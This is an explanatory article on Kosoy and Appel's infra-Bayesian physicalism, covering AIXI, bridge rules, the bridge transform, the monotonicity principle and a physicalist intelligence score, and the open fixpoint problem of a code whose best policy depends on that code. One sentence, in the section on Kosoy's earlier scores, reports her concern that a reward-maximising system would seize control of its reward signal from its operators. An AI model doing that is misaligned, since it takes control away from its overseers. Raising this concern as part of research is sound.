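# The fixpoint problem for agents whose best policy depends on their own source code

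## Agents, source code and the idea of a perfect agent

In decision theory and the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Theorists have long asked what a perfect agent would be, meaning one that does as well as any agent could with unlimited memory and computing time. In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and her co-author Alexander Appel asked this about agents that are part of the world they act in. Under their scoring method, the value of a course of behaviour depends on the source code of the agent that follows it. This creates a circular problem, because a perfect agent would need source code that produces the best behaviour, but that code also helps determine which behaviour is best. Kosoy and Appel remarked that the problem has no obvious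 solution for one class of agents, but they discussed it only in a short paragraph.

The older theory of perfect agents does not have this circularity because of the difference between a program and what the program does.

### Programs and policies

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, describes a small game that has all these parts. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. Suppose the game lasts two rounds.

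A history is the record of what the player has done and seen so far. Before the first round it is empty. Before the second it contains the first guess and the number of heads that came up, which makes nine possibilities, so the game has ten histories. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every history. The player has three possible guesses at each history, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies. One policy is to guess 1 in the first round, then guess 2 if the first toss gave two heads and 1 otherwise.

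A programmer can implement that policy in several ways. One program tests whether the last toss gave two heads, and outputs 2 if it did and 1 otherwise. Another looks up the answer in a table of ten lines, one per history. The programs differ in length and probably in running time, but they have the same policy because they make the same guess at every history.

The agent's code, c, is the text of its program. Its implemented policy, p(c), is the policy that the code carries out when it runs. A deterministic program that always reaches an answer has exactly one implemented policy. If one program implements a policy, infinitely many others do too, because a programmer can always add a step that doesn't change the policy.

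Each of the 59,049 policies has a code, because it fits in a finite table. A policy for an endless game is an infinite table, so it may have no code, because a program is a finite text. A policy is computable if some finite program gives its action at every history after finitely many steps, and uncomputable otherwise. Most policies for an endless game are uncomputable, because all programs fit in one numbered list and there are too many policies for any such list. This argument goes back to Georg Cantor.

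### Loss, prior and best policy

Ranking policies requires a loss, a number that is lower when the outcome is better. In the coin game, let the loss be 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The loss also depends on how the coins behave, which the player may not know. A prior is a probability distribution over the ways they might behave, fixed before play begins.

Suppose the prior gives probability 0.9 to two fair coins and 0.1 to two coins with heads on both sides. In the first round, a guess of 1 is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, and a guess of 2 is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, so the player should guess 1. If two heads come up, the probability of the two-headed coins rises from 0.1 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.225), or about 0.31. A guess of 2 now has an expected loss of about 0.52, against 0.65 for a guess of 1, so the player should switch to 2. Both programs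 above follow this policy. Its expected loss over the two rounds is about 1.06, the lowest any policy can achieve, compared with 1.10 for guessing 1 twice.

The calculation never asked which of the two programs was playing.

### The separated picture and its perfect agent

The standard theory also generally leaves out the agent's program. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) models the agent and environment as two machines connected by a pair of tapes. The agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes back an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. Each machine also has its own work tape, which the other cannot read, so the environment receives only the sequence of actions from the agent.

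The loss therefore depends only on the policy. The probability of a whole history is a product of two kinds of factor: the probability that the policy gives to each action, given the history so far, and the probability that the environment gives to each observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. Neither kind of factor contains the code, so two codes with the same implemented policy produce the same histories with the same probabilities. Since the expected loss is an average over histories, it is also the same for both codes and can be written as L(π), without c. Legg and Hutter count this as a merit. They leave open how the agent arrives at its actions (it might be an algorithm, an uncomputable function or a human pushing buttons), and they do not care whether it looks intelligent on the inside.

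Their score for an agent, universal intelligence, now usually called the Legg-Hutter measure, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π).

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the expected total reward of policy π in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a fixed reference computer. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) acts as a prior that favours simple environments, so an environment that takes three more bits to describe counts for an eighth as much. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, gets a very low score because it excels in one rather complex environment and does badly in nearly all others. Changing the sign of rewards turns them into losses, so the policy with the highest Υ has the lowest loss.

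The policy with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, which Hutter had devised some years earlier. At each step, AIXI takes all the environments that fit the history so far, weights them by simplicity, works through every possible future, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward from then on.

AIXI is perfect only relative to those weights. Hutter gives an example with two environments in which the agent can start with action A or action B. In one environment, starting with A leads to reward forever and starting with B leads to none. In the other, the results are reversed. No policy does well in both, so even a perfect agent can only be the best on average, and someone has to choose the weights for that average. That choice is open to dispute. Legg and Hutter concede that a different reference computer can change which of two agents scores higher, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective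 on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to motivate the definition.

AIXI is also uncomputable, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Some uncomputable functions are still limit computable, meaning that a program can keep printing guesses and from some point on print only the right answer, though nobody can tell when that point has come. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not limit computable by default, but that there is a limit computable version whose expected reward is within any chosen margin ε of the best. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes that any ideal of a "perfect agent" should be limit computable, which would rule out exact AIXI.

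Still, the ideal is well defined, because one can ask which policy has the lowest loss before asking whether any code carries it out. No code carries out AIXI, but that doesn't change which policy has the lowest loss. When the actions, the observations and the agent's lifetime are all finite, as in the coin game, both questions are easy to answer in principle, because one can check every policy and write the best one out as a table.

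### Why the boundary is a problem

Real agents run on hardware that is part of the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. AIXI is a good model of Alexei. It stands outside every world it considers and cannot be part of any of them, since those worlds are computable and AIXI is not. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's division of mind from matter, because in AIXI's model nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

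AIXI's guarantees cover environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only rise. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second agent running AIXI, the true environment falls outside the class that the first agent considers.

In another case, an agent's outcome depends on its code as well as its policy. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a box that allows each agent one of its ten prizes. An agent can take all ten by cracking the box, but working out how requires a very expensive computation, and the box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Suppose two programs both output the cracking action, but the first runs the long computation while the second prints an answer already written in its code. The first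 could overheat and leave with nothing, while the second leaves with ten prizes. Because their policies are identical, no function L(π) can give them different losses. Soares concludes that the Legg-Hutter measure is ill-defined wherever the universe cannot be cleanly divided into agent and environment.

Kosoy and Appel had other reasons for giving up the boundary, which Kosoy explained to Daniel Filan in the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. An agent behind a boundary needs hypotheses about its own observations, but the laws of physics describe fields and particles. To predict the pixels of a particular camera from those laws, one has to add rules that locate the agent in the world and translate the state of the world into what the agent sees. These are usually called bridge rules, and they are long and ugly even where the physics is short and elegant. Agents are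 given a prior that favours simplicity because the world seems to follow simple laws, but with bridge rules added, the agent's hypotheses are no longer simple.

Her example is a towel thrown over the camera, which turns every pixel black. One hypothesis is that physics is ordinary until all the pixels go black, when a constant of nature changes. A physicist would find this absurd, because nothing in the laws of physics singles out one camera under one towel, and an exception for it would take a long description. But in terms of the agent's own observations, "all pixels black" is about as short as a description can be, so an agent behind a boundary gives the hypothesis a fair amount of probability.

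The boundary also means that the agent takes its own existence as given. Evolution and cosmology help explain why observers like us exist, and people also use these theories to predict other things. An agent whose hypotheses cover only its own experience cannot form hypotheses about what happened before that experience began. Kosoy takes this inability to reason about origins as another sign that something has gone wrong.

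Bridge rules may take only a modest number of bits to specify, so an ideal learner would make only a modest number of early mistakes because of them. Kosoy and Appel considered this objection and answered that for practical learners, the number of mistakes can grow much faster than the number of bits. An agent that must guess a password, for instance, needs a number of tries that grows exponentially with the password's length. This answer is reasonable, but in 2021 they had not proved that their own framework learns any faster, and the case for it rested on examples like the towel.

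In their replacement, each hypothesis describes the universe from no one's point of view. The agent knows its own source code and searches that universe for places where the code is running. It should expect to see the inputs that the code receives there. Kosoy and Appel call such an agent physicalist. It models itself as a computation that the universe may or may not run, with no fixed line between itself and everything else. Wyeth and Hutter class this among the more extreme departures from the AIXI tradition. They think well of a milder one, in which AIXI and the environments it considers share a special oracle that puts them on the same level of computability.

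### A perfect agent inside the world

A physicalist agent locates itself by its source code, so its loss depends on its code as well as its policy. This loss is written L(c, π), where c is the code and π is the policy. Kosoy and Appel saw no obvious counterpart to AIXI as the perfect agent in this setting, partly because no program can reach the top of the intelligence score they had defined.

The two questions that could be separated for AIXI now depend on each other. Suppose someone fixes a source code, finds the policy that is best under the loss for that code, and writes a new program to carry out the policy. The new program has a different source code, so it may have a different loss, under which another policy may be best. Writing a program for that policy raises the same problem. A perfect agent would be a source code whose own policy is best under the loss for that code, so the process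 could stop there.

Mathematicians call such a stopping place a fixpoint, meaning an input that a function returns unchanged. The function that halves a number and adds 3 has the fixpoint 6, because 6/2 + 3 = 6. Some functions have no fixpoint, such as the one that adds 1. Kosoy and Appel left open a fixpoint problem that involves codes and policies instead of numbers. Every code defines a loss, and some policies may be the best possible by that loss. The problem is whether there is a code that, when it runs, carries out a policy that is best by the code's own loss.

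## How the loss comes to depend on the agent's own code

A physicalist agent can find where its code is running only if it has beliefs about programs as well as matter. Kosoy and Appel build the loss L(c, π) from such beliefs. Their agent starts out uncertain about what programs output, works out which programs a given universe runs, and then supposes that its own program behaves in a certain way.

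### Beliefs about programs

A computational universe assigns an output to each program in a finite collection, where every program outputs either 0 or 1. Ten programs give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 computational universes, only one of which has every output right. The agent doesn't know which one, much as most people couldn't say offhand whether 8,191 is prime.

Some programs never finish and so have no output. Kosoy told Filan that this bothered her and Appel at first, until they saw that they could assign such a program an output anyway. This does no harm, because no observation can contradict the assigned output.

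The collection includes the agent, since for each history h, one of the programs is "run code c on history h and report the action". If there are more than two actions, this takes several programs, one for each bit of the answer. The agent can therefore be uncertain about its own actions in the same way it is uncertain about any other computation.

A hypothesis jointly describes the computational universe y and the physical universe x. Here x is an entire history of the world, which each hypothesis may describe in its own terms, such as atoms or quantum fields. The link between x and y matters most. For example, if someone runs a program on a laptop and a digit appears on the screen, a good hypothesis ties that digit to the program's output.

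Kosoy and Appel use a set of probability distributions over the pairs (y, x), where an ordinary Bayesian would use only one, and judge every option by the worst distribution in the set. They had developed this approach, infra-Bayesianism, for agents whose hypotheses cannot describe the world in full. This limitation applies to any agent inside the world, since it cannot hold a complete description of something larger than itself.

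In the interview, Kosoy describes an infinite string of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern and the odd-numbered bits behave in some unknown way. A Bayesian might assume the odd bits are fair coin tosses. If they are not, the wrong assumption can also stop the Bayesian from learning the pattern in the even bits. An infra-Bayesian can use a set that contains every way the odd bits might behave, and so learn the pattern in the even bits without assuming anything about the odd ones.

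Suppose a bet costs 1 if a coin lands tails, and the agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.9. The expected loss is between 0.1 and 0.6, and the agent uses the worst case, 0.6. Kosoy and Appel also allow distributions whose probabilities add up to less than 1. For each distribution in the set, they add every distribution that gives each outcome a probability no higher than the original does. If losses are never negative, these additions don't change the worst case, but they matter once the agent makes suppositions about itself.

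### Which programs the universe runs

Roughly, a universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different. Kosoy and Appel turn this idea into a mathematical operation, the bridge transform, which takes a hypothesis about programs' outputs and physics and returns a belief that also covers which programs are running.

Their simplest case has one program, and an agent with no idea whether it outputs 0 or 1. Suppose the agent does know how a certain coin depends on the output:

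| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Output 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Output 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Whatever the output, heads has a probability of at least 0.4 and tails of at least 0.1. These add up to 0.5, and the coin can behave this way even if nothing in the world has computed the output. The other 0.5 goes to heads if the output is 0 and to tails if it is 1, so this part depends on the output. Its size is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Kosoy and Appel proved that the highest probability the agent can give to "the universe does not run this program" is 1 minus this distance, which is 0.5 here.

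To get this result, the bridge transform adds a third item, α, to each pair (y, x). This is the set of computational universes that the physical world leaves open. If every member of α has the same output for a program, the universe runs that program. If α contains members with different outputs, the universe doesn't run it, or runs it only in part. A distribution over triples (y, α, x) has to pass a test:

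1. The correct list of outputs, y, must belong to α.
2. Replace y by other lists according to any rule, leaving α and x alone. Discard the probability of every triple whose new list lies outside α. The original hypothesis must still allow what remains, once α is dropped.

The idea is that nobody could notice a change in outputs that physics has not recorded, so the hypothesis must permit the change.

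In the coin example, suppose the output is 0, and the agent gives 0.4 to "not run, heads", 0.1 to "not run, tails" and 0.5 to "run, heads". Changing the output to 1 removes the "run" part, because α contains only the output 0 there. This leaves 0.4 on heads and 0.1 on tails, within the 0.4 and 0.6 that the hypothesis allows for output 1. If the agent had given 0.5 to "not run, heads", the change would have left 0.5 on heads, more than the 0.4 that the hypothesis allows. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I*, which contains the proofs for the 2021 work, uses the same kind of replacement to show that no distribution can exceed the overlap.

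The overlap is only an upper limit on the probability that the program is not running. If the two rows of the table are identical, the overlap is 1 and the program may well not be running; if they have nothing in common, the overlap is 0 and the program is certainly running. The test never requires the agent to put any probability on "not run", so the agent may also consider it possible that the program runs in every case.

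The test also requires that the agent not know the program's output. If the hypothesis fixed the output at 0, changing it to 1 would always produce something the hypothesis forbids, so "not run" would get probability zero. An agent certain of every output would have to conclude that the universe runs every program. This is why an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, which is a single probability distribution, doesn't work here.

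The agent finds itself in the world by applying the bridge transform to its own code. Kosoy's example is an agent checking whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The relevant program is the agent's code c run with a red room as input, and its output is which hand to raise. If the physical universe would differ depending on that output, then the universe runs the program, which is all it means for the agent to see a red room. It makes no difference whether one computer runs the program or eighty do.

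An agent usually has several hypotheses, weighted by its prior, and it must transform each one before averaging them. Suppose that under one hypothesis a lamp is on exactly when a program outputs 1, and under another exactly when it outputs 0. Under both, the lamp reveals the output, so the program is running. If the agent first averaged the two with equal weight, the lamp would be on half the time whatever the output, and the program would seem not to be running.

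### Supposing that the agent follows a policy

To evaluate a policy π, the agent supposes that its code c behaves as π prescribes. It keeps only the distributions that give zero probability to c behaving otherwise, and takes the highest expected loss among them.

This too requires the agent to be uncertain about itself. Suppose it were certain that c outputs 0 and then considered what would happen if c output 1. The only distribution left would be the one whose probabilities are all zero. Its expected loss is zero, the lowest possible loss, so the agent would give the best possible rating to an action it is certain not to take.

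The obvious definition is that c follows π if it gives the same action as π on every history. Kosoy and Appel call this version naive. It resembles updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy in advance and sticks to it. They object that the naive version makes the agent responsible for copies of itself that someone has started with false memories.

In a small example of the trouble, an agent remembers testing two pills and finding that the blue one works. With probability 0.4 the memory is real, so the blue pill cures the patient, for a loss of 0, and the red one fails, for a loss of 1. With probability 0.6 a prankster has started the agent's code with this memory already in place, and the red pill is the cure. Under the naive version, the policy of giving the blue pill has an expected loss of 0.6, and the policy of giving the red pill has an expected loss of 0.4.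 The agent therefore gives the red pill, against its own test result, and it could not learn from any test of this kind as long as the prankster seemed likely enough.

In the version that Kosoy and Appel call fair (decision theorists also use the word for a condition on decision problems), the policy determines the output of c only on histories that are real memories. A history is real if the universe ran c at every earlier stage of it, c took the actions that the history records, and the history could occur with the agent's computer working properly. On any other history, the policy doesn't determine the output of c, and the agent assumes the worst about it.

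In the pill example, the loss in the prankster's world is now 1 whichever policy the agent considers. Giving the blue pill has a loss of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and giving the red pill has a loss of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1, so the agent trusts its memory and gives the blue pill.

That is a real drawback in the prankster's world, where the copy's choice does decide whether the patient recovers. The agent ignores an influence it has, in this example in the case it thought more likely. Kosoy and Appel accept this because an agent that cannot trust its memory cannot learn. But they had not proved that agents using the fair version do learn, so they called the definition tentative. Their one result in its favour was that whether c counts as following π depends only on what π does in situations it could actually get into.

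### The two ways the code enters

The loss of a policy can now be written as

L(c, π) = max E[ℓ_c(y, α)].

The maximum runs over the distributions in the agent's transformed prior that assign probability only to cases where c follows π in the fair sense. The function ℓ_c assigns a loss to each combination of correct outputs y and open possibilities α. This loss measures how bad it is when the universe runs certain programs and those programs have certain outputs.

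Nothing physical appears in ℓ_c, so an agent that wants diamonds has to pick a theory of physics in which it can define diamonds, and prefer that the universe run the computations in which that theory produces a lot of them. A simulated diamond is then worth as much as a real one. Kosoy concedes that people might object to this, but also finds it liberating, because the agent no longer has to decide what makes something real.

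Kosoy and Appel point out that the code affects L(c, π) in two ways. It can appear in ℓ_c, depending on what the agent values. In their example, if an agent maximises "my own happiness", ℓ_c changes when c changes, because "my" refers to whichever program the agent is. This doesn't happen if the agent maximises "Alice's happiness", because Alice is the same program whoever is trying to please her. The code also appears in the supposition that c follows π, whatever the agent values.

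For an agent that cares only about its own experience, the proposed ℓ_c is the lowest loss among all the histories that the universe has run c through. If a history breaks off early, its loss is that of its worst possible continuation. Because ℓ_c takes the lowest loss, only the best-off copy counts when several copies of the agent have had different experiences.

They give no example with two codes, but a very small world shows both effects. It contains one machine, which runs code c₁ once. A lamp turns on if c₁ outputs 1 and stays off if it outputs 0. Alice sits beside the lamp and reacts to what she sees. Another code, c₂, exists as text, but nothing in this world runs it. Both codes in fact output 1, so they have the same policy. The agent's only hypothesis describes this world correctly and leaves completely open what c₁ and c₂ output and how Alice reacts.

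Let losses run from 0 to 1. For the selfish agent, outputting 1 costs 0.2, outputting 0 costs 0.7 and never running costs 1. For the agent that cares about Alice, the loss is 0.2 if the universe runs Alice seeing light, 0.7 if it runs only Alice seeing darkness, and 1 if it runs neither. The formula gives these values of L(c, π):

| What the agent values | c₁, supposed to output 1 | c₁, supposed to output 0 | c₂, supposed to output 1 | c₂, supposed to output 0 |
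|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own experience | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice's experience | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A selfish agent with code c₁ can be sure that the universe runs it, because the lamp depends on its output. If its code is c₂ instead, it can't be sure, so it assumes the worst, and its loss is 1 whatever it does.

The lower row shows that the code matters even to an agent that never thinks of itself. If the agent's code is c₁, supposing that it outputs 1 means supposing that the lamp is on. If the agent's code is c₂, supposing that it outputs 1 leaves the output of c₁ open, and in the worst case c₁ outputs 0 and Alice sits in the dark. The loss is therefore 0.2 with code c₁ and 0.7 with code c₂, although the policy and Alice are the same in both cases. With code c₁ the only best policy is to output 1, while with code c₂ both policies are equally good.

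In Soares's box with the thermometer, two programs with the same policy had different losses because one gave off more heat. Here the world stays the same, and only the source code that the agent takes to be its own changes.

The difference between c₁ and c₂ would disappear if the hypothesis included the fact that they always have the same output. The lamp would then reveal the output of c₂ as well. By the definition above, the universe would count as running c₂, and the two columns for c₂ would match those for c₁. So the loss of a code depends partly on which mathematical facts are built into the prior.

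### A loss that doesn't require running the code

The table gives c₁ a loss of 0.7 for outputting 0, although c₁ in fact outputs 1. This is consistent because L(c, π) can be calculated without running c. The calculation uses the text of c to identify the program that the supposition is about, and it uses the prior's uncertainty about what that program outputs. Kosoy and Appel treat the code and the policy as independent variables at this stage, so any code can be paired with any policy, including policies that the code doesn't carry out.

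Finding the policy that c carries out, p(c), is a separate step that requires running c or reasoning about what it would do. Someone could therefore list the loss of every policy for a given code before knowing which of those policies the code carries out.

Kosoy and Appel also checked that the new loss agrees with the old one where the old one makes sense. They took an environment behind a boundary, like those that AIXI considers, and rewrote it as a physicalist hypothesis in which the only programs are c run on its histories. For a selfish agent, L(c, π) then equals the ordinary expected loss of π. The proof assumes that the agent can't use its computer to simulate itself in situations that never happen. They proved a similar result for agents with a general-purpose computer, provided the other programs are not entangled with the agent's choices.

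The ordinary loss does not include the code, but the rewritten hypothesis still does, since it describes a world built around c. An agent with different code would be in the position of c₂ beside the lamp. The equality also fails if the environment contains a predictor that simulates the agent in a situation that never arises, because a selfish physicalist counts what happens to the simulated copy as part of its own experience, while an agent behind a boundary does not.

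### The monotonicity principle and its removal

Since the bridge transform never rules out that a program is running, some preferences have no effect. Suppose the agent beside the lamp wants above all to keep Alice from seeing darkness. It assigns a loss of 1 whenever the universe runs Alice seeing darkness, and 0.2 if the universe runs only Alice seeing light. Even with the lamp on, the agent can't rule out that the universe is also running Alice seeing darkness somewhere else. In the worst case, the universe is doing so, so both policies of c₁ have a loss of 1 and the agent has no reason to turn the lamp on.

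Kosoy and Appel concluded that the loss might as well never increase when more programs run, which they named the monotonicity principle. Their reason is that any description of the world could be a coarse summary of a finer one. Even a complete account in terms of quantum fields might leave out some smaller structure that runs further programs, and an agent that looks for finer descriptions can never be sure that none remain.

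Oddly, nothing can then be worse for a selfish agent than death, and an additional copy of it can never make matters worse. If the agent can only ever see a red room or a green room, for example, seeing neither must be at least as bad as seeing one, and seeing one must be at least as bad as having copies that see both. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about.

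People don't seem to have preferences like this, since they can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel thought the most plausible explanation was that perfect physicalists obey the principle and humans are not perfect physicalists. They also considered that the formalism might be wrong, or that an agent need not rank death last because it can never be certain that death is the end. They thought accepting the principle and its consequences was the least plausible option.

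Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025) removes the principle and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. It renames the original operation the liberal bridge transform and introduces a conservative one. The conservative transform starts from the distributions in which α is as large as possible, so that no more programs run than the hypothesis requires. It then adds the distributions needed to make the result consistent when outputs change. With this version, an agent can be certain that a program isn't running. When the lamp is on, the universe does not run Alice seeing darkness, so outputting 1 has a loss of 0.2 and outputting 0 has a loss of 1, which now gives the agent a reason to turn the lamp on.

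Kosoy and Appel considered a cruder form of this idea in 2021 and decided against it. They wanted new information only to remove possibilities, never to add them, and they expected that giving up this property would interfere with learning. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* confirms that the conservative transform lacks the property. The counterexample has one physical state and one program with two possible outputs. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the conservative transform makes it certain that the program isn't running. If the agent then learns the output, the program counts as running, which the agent had previously ruled out. Ogren regards the missing connection to learning theory as the biggest remaining gap in the framework, and the fair counterfactual still lacks its intended proof.

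The revision doesn't change how agents are scored. It doesn't define a new counterfactual, a loss for policies or a measure of intelligence, and it cites the 2021 work for a full description of a physicalist agent. The loss function still takes the same two inputs, y and α, so one can put the conservative transform into the formula for L(c, π). The code still enters the formula both through the agent's values and through the supposition that c follows π. All eight losses in the table for c₁ and c₂ stay the same.

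The choice of loss functions does change. A selfish agent with several copies, for example, no longer has to care only about the best-off one. This can change which policies are best for a given code, as it did when the agent wanted to spare Alice the dark. Ogren doesn't discuss the fixpoint problem, but since the best policy still depends on the code, the definitions imply that the problem remains.

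## The intelligence score and why a program cannot score infinity

The loss L(c, π) compares policies for a fixed code c. But a code carries out only one policy, p(c), so Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) adds a score for the code itself. The score depends on how likely a randomly chosen policy is to do as well as p(c).

### From loss to score

The score is called physicalist intelligence, and its definition is

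g(c) = −log₂ Pr_{π∼ξ}[L(c, π) ≤ L(c, p(c))].

Here ξ is the baseline mixture, a probability distribution over policies, and π ∼ ξ means that π is a random draw from it. The expression in square brackets says that the drawn policy has a loss no higher than that of the policy c carries out, and Pr is the probability that this is true. The logarithm converts the probability into bits, so halving the probability adds one bit to the score. If one draw in 1,024 would do as well as the agent, the agent scores 10 bits. (Kosoy and Appel leave the base of the logarithm open; base 2 gives bits.)

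The full notation also lists the prior ζ over hypotheses and the loss function. These and the code c stay fixed during the comparison, so every drawn policy is judged by the loss for c.

Suppose an agent acts once and has eight possible actions. It then has eight policies, and ξ gives each a probability of 1/8.

| Losses of the eight policies | What c carries out | Policies that do at least as well | Score |
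|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, ..., 0.8 | The best policy | 1 of 8 | 3 bits |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, ..., 0.8 | The second best | 2 of 8 | 2 bits |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, ..., 0.8 | The worst | 8 of 8 | 0 bits |
| Four at 0.1, four higher | One of the four best | 4 of 8 | 1 bit |
| All at 0.1 | Any policy | 8 of 8 | 0 bits |

When four of the eight policies tie for best, each scores only 1 bit, although no policy could do better. When all eight tie, the agent scores 0 whatever it does. The selfish agent with code c₂ beside the lamp also scores 0 whatever it does, because both its policies had a loss of 1. If ξ gives the two policies equal weight, c₂ scores 0 bits and c₁ scores 1 bit, even though both codes output 1.

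A higher score therefore doesn't mean a lower loss. A code whose eight policies all have a loss of 0.1 scores 0. A code with one policy that has a loss of 0.6 and seven that are worse scores 3 bits if it carries out the best one, so it is more intelligent by this definition even though its loss is higher.

In longer games, many ties are unavoidable. The coin game has 59,049 policies, and for a selfish agent playing it, L(c, π) equals the ordinary expected loss. A player who guesses 1 in the first round never uses the table entries for histories that begin with a guess of 0 or 2. Only four of the ten entries affect how any given policy plays, so the policies fall into 81 groups of 729 that play identically. If all policies have equal weight, the best one scores log₂ 81, or about 6.3 bits. Guessing 1 twice is the next best way to play and scores about 5.3 bits. Its expected loss is only 0.04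 higher, but the score depends on how many policies do at least as well, and that number is twice as large.

### Kosoy's earlier scores

Kosoy had been working on such a score since 2013. She started from the measure in *Universal Intelligence*, which draws a boundary between the agent and its environment and defines the agent's goals by a reward signal. In *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014), she objects to both features and notes that a real system built to maximise such a signal would tend to seize control of it from its operators.

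In her 2013 attempt, Kosoy placed the agent's machine inside the universe and asked how good it would be to load a given program into it. The simplest measure was the expected utility (the opposite of loss) given that the machine contained the program. She rejected this because it gives a program credit for being more common in fortunate universes, even if it does nothing to make them fortunate. She also considered an imaginary intervention that inserts the program regardless of what happened before, but this leaves out the effect of any other agent who predicted the program and acted on the prediction.

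Kosoy's third version replaced the score with a definition: a program is maximally intelligent if it is the best program, given that the universe is the sort that gives rise to that program. This definition is already circular in the same way as the later fixpoint problem, since the program helps set the standard it is judged by. By 2014 she thought the approach unsatisfactory.

The 2014 metric treats a program's score as the value of a decision about what to program into a robot. Assessing that decision requires reasoning about a program's consequences without first proving which program the robot contains. Kosoy gives every mathematical statement an initial probability of 1/2, then rules out contradictions up to a length limit. A higher limit allows more reasoning, and she raises it as far as possible while the choice of program still has a positive probability.

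The universe also has to be one in which a robot can work. A hypothesis H, whose description is L(H) bits long, gets the weight

2^(−L(H)) · (1 − e^(−t(H)/t)).

The first factor favours simple hypotheses, as in AIXI's prior. In the second, t(H) is how long the hypothesis agrees with a built-in model of the robot, and t is the time over which that model should hold. If a hypothesis contradicts the model immediately, its weight is zero.

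The highest scorer on this metric has no simple description comparable to AIXI. A program's computations take time and have side effects in the universe where it is scored, so which program is best depends on those effects. But a highest scorer exists among programs of any given length, because there are finitely many and each has a score. The metric compares programs directly, so it doesn't require a program to be best by a standard that changes with the program.

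Kosoy revised the metric in a sequel on 8 March 2014, because an agent that discovered even a small early violation of the built-in model could lose all grounds for trusting its own mind. The revised metric uses an ideal universe, where nothing can tamper with the machine, and a physical universe, where the agent's utility is counted. The only link between them is logical. The program in the ideal machine is evidence about what its imperfect copies do in the physical universe. This made the time parameter t unnecessary.

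In a later proposal, for agents behind a boundary, Kosoy compared policies by the length of their descriptions. An agent scored highly if every policy that did at least as well needed a long description, after a deduction for the complexity of the agent's goals and prior. She noted that if the goals and prior are fixed, this is essentially the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, which is based on how small a share of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved. The 2021 score also measures how rare an agent's performance is, but it again treats the agent as part of the world. It ranks policies for a code that already exists, whereas the 2014 metrics assigned a value to the decision to write the code.

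### The length of the code limits the score

The agent's own policy always does at least as well as itself. The probability in the definition of g is therefore at least ξ(p(c)), the weight that the baseline mixture gives to that policy, and so

g(c) ≤ −log₂ ξ(p(c)).

With eight equally weighted policies, the limit is 3 bits.

Kosoy and Appel suggest simplicity priors for both ζ and ξ. One way to draw a policy from such a ξ is to write a program at random, tossing a fair coin for each bit, and to start again if the program doesn't compute a policy. No complete program in the language can be the beginning of another, so that it is clear when to stop. Each attempt produces any particular n-bit program with probability 2^(−n). A policy that has an n-bit program therefore has a weight of at least 2^(−n), and an agent that carries it out scores at most n bits. The shortest program for the policy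 gives the tightest limit, which is the policy's Kolmogorov complexity.

The agent's code is itself a program for p(c). If the code is one kilobyte long, or 8,000 bits, the agent can score at most 8,000 bits. If the agent and ξ use different languages, the limit rises by the length of a translator between the two. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites the general theorems behind this, which show that changing the reference computer changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. So changing the language of ξ changes g by at most a constant, provided the losses stay the same. No such limit applies to changes in ζ, because a different prior over hypotheses can change the losses and reorder the policies.

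Longer code doesn't guarantee a higher score. A programmer could fill the unused entries of a table with random actions, making the policy as complex as they liked. The score would stay the same, because simpler policies would do just as well. The score g can't exceed the length of the shortest program for any policy that does at least as well as the agent's own.

*Complexity and Intelligence* describes a similar limit for the halting problem, which is to tell which programs eventually stop. If a solver is right about every program up to a certain size, that size is at most the solver's own complexity plus a small constant. A solver again needs high complexity to cover large programs, but high complexity is not enough, since random noise has the most complexity of all.

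The limit also doesn't depend on how much work a program does. A short program might search an astronomical number of policies, but its score still can't exceed its length. A note added to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 survey of her research programme, raises a related concern about another measure, ADAM, which might give some very agentic programs a relatively low score because explicit optimisation algorithms are simple. The note gives an argument for this but no proof.

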